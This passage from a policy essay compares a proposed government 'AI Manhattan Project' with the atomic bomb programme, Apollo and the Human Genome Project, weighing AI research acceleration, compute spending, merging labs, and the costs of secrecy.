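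Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic would also have bought more computers for experiments, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. On that assumption AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50 percent. Tadepalli uses a simple model of the rate of software progress:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

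Doubling computing power alone makes progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling the rate without more computing power would require multiplying research labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Doubling both doubles the rate. The formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a large budget can speed up AI research in a way it could not speed up nuclear physics in 1932.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments would prevent AI from speeding up research, but still considers such a shortage plausible later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted details of its analysis of bottlenecks.

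### Several routes and quick answers

The fourth signal, parallel approaches, also looks favourable. The Manhattan Project had several methods of separating uranium and a second route through plutonium, so the failure of one would not have ended the programme. Similarly, between 2023 and 2025, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept OpenAI's models improving while its pretraining barely advanced. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared.

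These routes are less independent than they seem, because nearly all leading language models use the transformer design and reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. If such models can't acquire some ability that AGI needs, both routes could fail, much as several Covid-19 vaccines of the same type could have failed for the same reason. This is partly why Chessen and Martell want public funding for neglected designs.

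Feedback comes faster for some kinds of work than for others. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof much faster than a person can judge a business plan, so developers can train and test models on enormous numbers of programming and proof problems. 虎嗅网 reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents independently completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Developers can also try many ideas on small models before a large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. Davidson warns that some improvements may work only in large models, so small experiments could miss them.

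Quick feedback may also make progress look more general than it is. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes a similar point about the Anthropic assessment, since much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A crash programme is therefore more likely to produce quick results in coding and mathematics than in work where success takes months to judge.

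### What the spending implies now

The sixth signal is the behaviour of people who may know more than the public does. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Levin and Maas applied the same idea to AI budgets. In 2020 no AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Levin and Maas reasoned that rich companies would have spent far more if anyone had been able to make a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

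Private investment in American AI reached $286 billion in 2025, more than three times the annual cost of the sprint that Levin and Maas imagined. They wrote that if a laboratory suddenly sought and attracted much more money, it had probably found productive ways to use it. So high spending in 2026 is evidence for a runway if low spending in 2020 was evidence against one.

High spending today is weaker evidence about how close AGI is than low spending was in 2020. Low spending was hard to explain if informed people thought AGI was close, but companies now need data centres to serve paying customers and would build many of them even if AGI were decades away. Investors also copy one another, so their investments don't all reflect separate judgements about the science.

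The original inference may have been wrong even in 2020. Today's models descend from systems like GPT-3, with far more computing power, better data and added reinforcement learning. If this approach does lead to AGI, the field may already have been on the runway in 2020, or very near it, while almost everyone with money failed to notice. If so, the behaviour of key actors is a poor guide to whether a field is on the runway, since DARPA had earlier thought it was when it wasn't, and investors may have made the opposite mistake.

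What companies hide and disclose offers some further evidence. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, which implies that it thinks it knows how to make faster progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, although they help competitors, because he wants companies to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, who also wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, responded with Anthropic's loss curve. Both men seem to take rapid progress seriously, though their companies also benefit when investors take it seriously.

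Private spending also affects how much a government sprint could add. Levin and Maas defined a sprint as ten to a hundred times larger than existing projects and beyond the means of private companies. The largest technology companies each spend more than $30 billion a year on data centres and equipment, so a project ten times the size of one of these budgets would cost over $300 billion a year. If AI is on a runway, companies have already taken it part of the way, and a government could speed it up less with money alone than the Army could in 1942.

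### Whether AGI has a finish line

Levin and Maas thought a sprint would need a goal as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the Moon. AGI is still not defined that clearly. Someone who defines it by economically useful work could say it has arrived, while someone who requires every human mental ability could say it has not. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, a commentary written after the film *Oppenheimer*, calls the end goals of AI amorphous and concludes that the Manhattan Project's engineering-first approach does not suit them.

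Some narrower goals have clear finish lines. The clearest are in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid. One such goal is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that the proof checker Lean accepts. But a government could reach many such goals without learning how far it was from AGI.

Automating AI research looks like a more useful target, since it could speed up everything else. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count AI as a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Benjamin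 Todd reached a similar date by extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of the year.

This definition is easier to apply than most definitions of AGI because it concerns one kind of work and a choice that a company might face. But companies will probably keep using people and AI together, so outsiders may never see a company make that choice. A company might also keep its human researchers for safety or legal reasons after they stop contributing much.

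Anthropic has tried a numerical threshold instead. Its safety policy applies extra scrutiny when the company observes or expects that AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as a sign that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an earlier warning threshold.

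The result of the Trinity test was not open to this kind of dispute. Anthropic's threshold contains a number, but checking whether it has been met requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. Laye's proposed tenfold speed-up had the same problem. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well below and well above the threshold. A company could treat such an uncertain estimate as a reason for caution, since it can tighten its safeguards before it is sure. The leaders of a crash programme would find the estimate harder to use, because they would need to know when to change plans or stop.

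Automating AI research might not produce superintelligence either. Davidson separates the claim that AI will soon do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He finds METR's evidence strong on the first claim but only moderate on the second, because computing power could still limit progress once human labour no longer does. A government could therefore automate AI research on schedule and still not know whether superintelligence was one year away or twenty.

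## Whether central control makes the work faster

A government that took charge of AI development could add money for chips and researchers, and coordination in deciding who works on what. The Manhattan Project had plenty of both, so its speed alone doesn't show which mattered more. AI development already has money without central coordination, because companies spend enormous sums in competition with one another.

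### The bomb's budget in 2026 dollars

Stine calculated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in their most expensive year. Apollo cost far more in total, $98 billion compared with $22 billion in 2008 dollars, mainly because it lasted almost three times as long. The peak share is the better guide to how hard the country was trying.

Converting that share into today's money requires a figure for GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That implies:

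$840 billion ÷ 0.025 = $33.6 trillion

$33.6 trillion × 0.004 = $134 billion

A programme on the same scale would therefore cost about $134 billion a year at its peak. The table compares this with current spending. The four companies' own forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), OpenAI's commitment comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026), and the estimate for Anthropic comes from *Our latest work* (Epoch AI).

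| Spending | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US GDP | Compared with the historical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to 2026 | 134 | 0.4% | 1 |
| US data centres and equipment | 840 | 2.5% | 6.3 times |
| The part of this above the 2015–2022 trend | 437 | 1.3% | 3.3 times |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all capital spending | 720–740 | 2.1–2.2% | 5.4–5.5 times |
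| OpenAI, computing only | about 50 | 0.15% | 0.4 times |
| Anthropic, computing only | about 40 | 0.12% | 0.3 times |

These rows overlap, and some include spending unrelated to AI. For example, only about $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. The 1.3 percent figure is the most cautious measure of the boom because it counts only the country's spending above the earlier trend, but it is still more than three times the historical peak.

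No single AI developer has reached that peak, however. The 0.4 percent spent on the bomb went to one organisation with one goal, and OpenAI would have to nearly triple its spending on computing to match it.

Government money would matter more if private money ran short. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases and outside lenders. Technology companies also have to reassure shareholders, which Groves did not have to do when he ran the Manhattan Project. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. A government could promise to keep paying through a bad year, though Congress cut Apollo's budget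 before the first moon landing.

American energy research suggests that money alone is not enough. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on it in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average, yet most observers consider it less successful. Stine points out that energy policy had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and that its products had to sell on the market. For bombs and Moon rockets, the government was the customer. An AGI programme would probably also have conflicting goals and need to sell its products on the market.

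### How large a training run a government could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a national project combining private computing resources with a budget like Apollo's could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and they thought it would put the project roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

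They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8 percent of GDP. This was the share that all of NASA received at its peak, twice Stine's figure for Apollo alone. Hardware would take 80 percent of the money, and each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. The run would last 100 days, with the chips working at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Berg and Ho started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and doubled this to allow for less precise arithmetic:

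Hardware, valued at first-year performance: 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion = $779 billion

Computation: 779 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A second method counted the chips that American companies were already on course to buy. It gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the headline figure lies between the two results. With Stine's figure of 0.4 percent, the first method would give about 0.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still about 2,800 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

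The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government used its emergency powers to put the project first. They did not model a war over Taiwan or the higher prices the extra demand would cause. They also left out the time developers need for trial runs before a big increase in scale, though they acknowledged the problem. This omission is serious because a larger budget would do little to shorten those trials.

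Private spending has clearly overtaken the project's budget, since $840 billion a year is more than three times $244 billion. Companies have probably overtaken its supply of chips too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, after a year in which the total tripled. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13.3 million. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that held for 2026, the total by December would be:

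20 + (2.5 × 13.3) = 53 million

If just over half of these chips were available to American companies, they would have the project's 27 million a year early.

No company has announced a training run close to the size Berg and Ho described. The largest that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one four-hundredth of the national project's run. Newer models may have used much more, but developers rarely publish the figure. Companies divide their chips among several laboratories, thousands of experiments and a very large number of customers. A government could concentrate those chips on one training run without spending more on hardware.

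### What pooling the computers would add

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.74, Google DeepMind 1.58, Anthropic 1.19, Meta 1.00 and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, 0.62. The figures are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, but the middle estimates give:

6.13 ÷ 1.74 = 3.5

A merged project would have had 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so that advantage equals roughly nine months of growth. Berg and Ho similarly estimated that pooling alone would bring the trend forward by about a year.

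Even this probably overstates the benefit. Counting in H100-equivalents treats chips as interchangeable, but Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips need different software and are in data centres far apart. Engineers would have to rewrite a lot of code or keep running separate systems.

The project could get more computing power by turning customers away. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users, so closing ChatGPT would have roughly doubled what it had for research. It would also have ended most of the company's income and cut off the feedback that helps it improve its models. The project could also take chips from other businesses, since the five developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of that computing power, according to Epoch AI, so the government would mostly take chips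 from them and their customers. Groves did something similar with scarce metals, but he did it during a war.

Markets also move chips to the developers that can use them best. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of one SpaceXAI data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if Anthropic and OpenAI began with 20 percent of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. The government would then have much less computing power left to pool.

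### Several routes to one bomb

The case for coordination depends on what the Manhattan Project's leaders did with their authority. Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch found in *Lost Roots* (2010) that the project was little like the textbook method of fixing a plan and then controlling costs and deadlines. Its leaders did not know which techniques would work, so they paid for several at once and changed course as results came in. The teams behind the Atlas and Polaris missiles did much the same in the 1950s. Lenfle and Loch trace the emphasis on detailed plans and fixed phases largely to the Pentagon of the 1960s. Someone who followed a single master plan in order to imitate the Manhattan Project would therefore be copying a later style of management.

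Uranium enrichment shows how the earlier style worked. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is chemically identical to the rest and slightly lighter. In May 1942 Vannevar Bush's advisers were considering three ways of separating it (centrifuges, magnets and porous barriers) and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. James Conant, Bush's deputy, feared that dropping the wrong method could give Germany a lead of several months. The advisers recommended pursuing all five. By the end of the year the project's leaders had abandoned the centrifuge and reduced one type of reactor to a backup.

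The surviving methods all had problems. In the electromagnetic plant, magnets bent a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more tightly into separate collectors. The first magnets short-circuited in late 1943, and the manufacturer had to rebuild them. In gaseous diffusion, pumps forced a uranium gas through thousands of barriers with microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more often. Workers began putting up the enormous building before anyone had a satisfactory barrier. In January 1944 Groves ordered a factory to remove its equipment for making one type of barrier and prepare to make another.

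A further method came from outside the project. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was separating uranium by heating it as a liquid in tall columns. Groves and his advisers had shown little interest, but Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress in the spring of 1944 and urged Groves to reconsider. Contractors had part of a plant running about three months after starting work. It could raise the share of uranium-235 only to about 0.9 percent, which was useless for a bomb but helpful to the other plants. By the spring of 1945 the project was using the three methods in sequence:

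| Stage | Approximate share of uranium-235 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% |
| Thermal diffusion, the Navy's method | 0.9% |
| Gaseous diffusion | 7% |
| Electromagnetic separation | more than 80% |

Groves deserves credit for combining methods that had begun as rivals, but he could add the thermal method only because the Navy had kept funding research he did not control.

The redesign of the plutonium bomb was a similar escape. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained too much plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of metal into another. With this plutonium, stray neutrons would start the reaction before the pieces had fully joined, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. The gun design still worked for uranium, but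 by then the Army was building Hanford to make plutonium.

From 1943, Seth Neddermeyer led a small team working on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium, when most of his colleagues preferred a gun design. When Oppenheimer gave up on the plutonium gun in July 1944, he could therefore expand work that already existed. He created one new division for the explosives and another for the physics of the weapon. Several groups tried different ways of measuring test implosions, some with X-rays and some with a radioactive source inside the sphere. Oppenheimer could move hundreds of people in weeks, whereas separate laboratories might have gone on defending their own designs. But his authority would have been much less useful if he had closed Neddermeyer's team a year earlier.

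In hindsight, the duplication did very little to speed up the first bomb. Plutonium alone would have been enough for the Trinity test in July 1945, and uranium alone for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later. Gaseous diffusion and the electromagnetic plant each cost around half a billion dollars, about a quarter of the budget. But nobody in 1942 could have known which route to cut. Stine puts the original estimate for the whole project at about $148 million, which was too low by a factor of nearly fifteen.

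Apollo had less need to pursue several routes at once. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon and in 1962 chose to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. Engineers understood rockets and orbits well enough to work out most of the advantages on paper. Parallel routes are worth pursuing when such analysis cannot settle the choice. AI developers are closer to the position of the bomb's builders, since they still have to train a model to find out what it can do.

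### Germany's rival groups

The German uranium project was neither a priority nor unified. The army began sponsoring it in 1939, but early in 1942 concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed most of the work to a civilian research council. That June, Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and asked for so little money that Speer did not treat a bomb as a serious prospect. The project cost about 8 million reichsmarks, or $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

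German research groups competed for scarce uranium and heavy water, and nobody made them pool it. Heisenberg arranged his uranium in plates for years, even though Kurt Diebner's rival group was getting better results with cubes. Heisenberg's last reactor, at Haigerloch in 1945, used cubes but was too small to sustain a chain reaction. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) concludes that pooling the groups' materials would have brought Germany significantly closer to a working reactor.

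These German groups were rivals, but nearly all of them relied on heavy water to slow the neutrons, partly because a 1941 experiment with impure graphite had suggested that graphite would not work. Fermi's team in Chicago used purer graphite and succeeded. The German groups therefore duplicated one another's work and left a good alternative almost unexplored.

Even so, poor coordination was not the main cause of the failure. A united German project with $2 million might have built a small reactor, but it could not have paid for anything like Oak Ridge or Hanford. The German case is therefore stronger evidence that commitment matters than that a single chain of command does.

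### Merging the AI laboratories

Supporters of a merger can fairly say that today's AI companies, like the German groups, hide results from one another, so several of them pay to make the same discovery. Nearly all of them also depend on transformers. A single project could share what each company has learned and move some of the duplicated effort to neglected designs. The present market doesn't make a company do that if its investors want a better chatbot next quarter.

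But a single project could also make everyone share one laboratory's mistake. If the government had merged the industry in 2023 and put OpenAI's team in charge of training, the whole country might have shared that team's long stall in pretraining. Instead, Anthropic and Google could continue with their own methods. Successful ideas still spread, as when other companies followed OpenAI in training models to reason at length.

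The effect of bureaucracy is harder to measure, but even a modest delay would matter. A merger that disrupted research for nine months would cancel most or all of the advantage from having 3.5 times the computing power. Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December. That was fairly quick, but both laboratories already had the same owner and used the same chips. Five competing companies would also have to agree on who was in charge, which products to drop and what to pay their shareholders. Some of their best researchers might leave rather than work for the government.

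### A central budget with separate teams

The history supports central control in which the government commits resources for years and can move them quickly, but pursues several methods until evidence rules them out. The Manhattan Project worked roughly this way, and so did Operation Warp Speed, which paid for different types of vaccine without merging their makers. There is weak evidence that merging the AI laboratories would speed up the work. Whether the government should merge them for other reasons, such as reducing the pressure to race, is a separate question.

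Companies already pay for most of the computing used in AI, so the government would not need to. It could speed up the construction of power plants, promise financing if investors withdrew, and require companies that accept its help to share some results. The clearest need for public money is in approaches that companies neglect. A tenth of a Manhattan-sized budget would be about $13 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so $13 billion could fund about thirty teams at that level. Each team should have enough to find out which alternatives to the transformer improve as they get larger, though not enough to train a frontier model in 2026.

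Someone would then have to close the failing projects and expand the successful ones. That is harder in AI than it was at Los Alamos, where one measurement ruled out the gun-type plutonium bomb. A new model design that performs worse than transformers at small scale might still outperform them at a larger one, so its supporters would have good reason to ask for another year.

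## Whether secrets can be kept, and what secrecy costs

A government that funded several AI teams would have to decide what they could share with one another and with outsiders. Advocates of a secret project think that hiding the work would preserve the country's lead. Their main precedent, the atomic bomb, gives this view mixed support. Germany apparently learned very little about how the Americans were building the bomb, but the Soviet Union had a detailed description of it within months of the first test.

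### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard began to worry about secrecy before anyone had discovered fission. In 1934 he patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Most physicists were unimpressed. In Katja Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein defends them on the grounds that nobody then knew of a reaction that would do what Szilard described.

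When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

By March their experiments at Columbia University had shown that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf then telegraphed a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the submission would establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.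 Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted it would work.

Joliot refused. The American government's official account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a single American letter already published in a journal. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken news report had convinced the French that Americans had already announced the result. The plan also seemed to come from two refugees who could not speak for anyone else.

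On 22 April 1939 Joliot's group in France published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, enough to sustain a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later. But withholding the estimate might not have delayed others much. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer had all independently thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week.

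Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one proposing that a reactor could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. That June, two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, without realising that it mattered for building a bomb. Other physicists protested, and within weeks American physicists were censoring their own field without the government's help. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them.

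Fermi's paper on how few neutrons carbon absorbs may have been the most valuable one they held back, because it suggested that a graphite reactor would work. German physicists later gave up on graphite, and Weart thinks that publishing the figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this seem less likely. The German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The best American graphite of 1942 contained the equivalent of about 1.4, largely because it was made from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The German army knew by February 1942 that boron had affected its results, but it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make, and Fermi's paper would not have changed that.

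In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Grace also examined Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that they probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events could have gone, but may have made little actual difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard's efforts had a more lasting effect in the United States. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' review system, which its founders had expected to be temporary, gradually became the Army's secrecy system.

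### Compartmentalization and its critics

Leslie Groves considered compartmentalization the heart of the project's security. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how far the Army took it. The Army divided up factory blueprints so that few people could work out what a plant was for, and had suppliers make and assemble equipment in different places. Some workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. In June 1943, a written agreement specified which scientists in Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange information, and on which subjects.

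Groves thought this made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting". Many scientists disagreed. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because he found the policy depressing. James Franck, another physicist, conceded after the war that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said the secrecy had wasted talent and time.

Szilard told Congress that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartmentalization had not kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235. If he was right, most of the damage came before Groves took command in 1942. American scientists learned in 1941 that a uranium bomb was practical, largely from a British report that the head of the American uranium committee had filed away without showing them. The delay is therefore evidence against letting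 one official keep important results from scientists, but it is weak evidence of how much harm Groves's rules did.

Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. To make the plant safe, he had to explain physics that the Army had kept from them. A secret AI project could have the same problem if the engineers running a model did not know that another team had seen it behave dangerously.

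Oppenheimer won an exception to compartmentalization for weekly colloquia at Los Alamos, which he held at first over objections from Groves and other officers. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that all staff members could attend and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything. The Nuclear Museum notes that compartmentalization remained in force for most other workers. The isolated site, with its fence and censored mail, made this compromise possible. But the compromise also meant that a spy on the scientific staff could learn about far more than his own work.

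### What reached Moscow

Groves's security officers worried about Oppenheimer while another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1943 one officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have connections to the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway, because he considered him essential and thought that finishing the bomb quickly mattered most. Fuchs, a German refugee in the British programme, was already spying by then, and he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also spied there.

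Few of these spies did it for money. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and its recruiters had more success when they appealed to the good of the world. Army investigators broke up spying at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but they did not learn of the leaks from Los Alamos until after the war. They found no German espionage against the project, though Germany does not seem to have tried very hard.

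Even a perfectly loyal staff could not have hidden everything. Like Georgy Flyorov, German and Japanese physicists noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing, according to *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Barak, 2023). Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, because governments hesitate to spend heavily on something that may not work. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that secret, and Stalin greatly expanded his programme.

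Six days later the US government released the Smyth Report, an account of the project. Groves had commissioned the report to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. A sentence in the first version mentioned reactor poisoning, the xenon problem that had shut down the first large reactor at Hanford, and the censors removed it from the next. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned of the problem by noticing the deletion.

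The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Trinity and almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to Houghton. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If so, perfect security would have kept the United States ahead for five or six years. The surprise hastened the next stage of the arms race. After Americans detected the test, a small group of scientists and officials began pressing for a hydrogen bomb, as Wellerstein (2026) recounts in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*.

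### Ord's warning about safety work

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. His dates suggest a wider range, and the length of the delay depends on what counts as the breakthrough.

| Secret | When the Americans or British had it | When the Soviet Union learned it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb was practical (British report) | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
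| A reactor could make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
| A reactor could run on natural uranium | July 1939 as an idea; December 1942 in practice | March 1943 | 44 months or 3 months |
| Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | July 1945, when it was tested | October 1945 | 3 months |

Ord argues that research on safety and control has to happen alongside the development of AI. Some people have suggested that developers should make AI more powerful first and concentrate on safety just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord replies that even with security like that of Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind by then, leaving almost no time for safety work. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this well, helped by communist sympathisers abroad. But he suspects that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate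 future leakers much as communism motivated those sympathisers.

This argument leaves out the time and materials a rival needs to use a stolen secret. The Soviet Union had the detailed design three months after Trinity, yet it needed almost another four years to test a bomb, because uranium was scarce and it still had to build reactors and chemical plants. A rival who learns an AI secret may also need chips and time for training, so leaked ideas do not necessarily eliminate a lead. Ord's advice is still sound, because the leader of a secret project cannot know how much of the lead is left. American officials did not learn what Fuchs had passed on until after the Soviet test. An AI project that postponed safety work until it believed it was two years ahead could discover too late that its lead was only a few months.

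### What Celera's restrictions cost

Estimates of the harm done by the Manhattan Project's secrecy are mostly guesses. The Human Genome Project offers better evidence, because a private company sequenced the same genome at the same time and restricted access to its results.

In 1996 the leaders of the public Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put new stretches of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases within 24 hours. They did not want laboratories to hoard data or patent raw sequence. Two years later the biologist Craig Venter helped found Celera Genomics, which planned to sequence the genome faster and sell access to its database. Celera could download the public project's data every day and combine it with its own, but the public project could not use Celera's data.

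When Celera published its draft of the human genome in 2001, academics could read it and download limited amounts for free, but companies had to pay to use it for commercial research. Nobody could redistribute the data freely. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

The economist Heidi Williams used this difference in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared genes that only Celera had sequenced at first with genes already in the public databases. For each gene, she counted later papers on its links to human traits and diseases and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. The public project might have sequenced the more promising genes first, which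 would exaggerate the effect, so Williams also followed the same genes over time. Research on Celera's genes increased once they became public.

Celera's restrictions reduced later research even though they lasted two years at most and covered data that academics could already read. A secret AGI project would hide much more, though its own staff could continue the research internally. Celera's challenge also prompted the public project to bring forward its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003. A closed rival can therefore speed up the first discovery even while its restrictions slow down later work.

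The problem seems to have been restricted access rather than ownership itself. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had, on average, no measurable effect on later research. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention, so other researchers can at least learn from it. AI companies could in principle protect their income in a similar way, by publishing a method and charging for its use. Publishing would not help a government that wanted to keep the method from a rival state.

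### Who could check the project

Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes or object to a project's aims. As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war production. In 1943 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to stop looking into a large plant in Washington State, the Hanford plutonium works, and Truman agreed. Truman became vice-president in January 1945, but nobody briefed him on the bomb. He received his first full briefing on 25 April, almost two weeks after Roosevelt's death had made him president and less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

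Congress fared little better. The seven leaders who learned about the bomb in 1944 did so only because the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year and could no longer hide the cost in the Army's ordinary budget. They promised their support and helped keep other members uninformed. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including the persistent Albert Engel, visited Oak Ridge in May 1945. They came back satisfied, but by then the project had spent most of its money.

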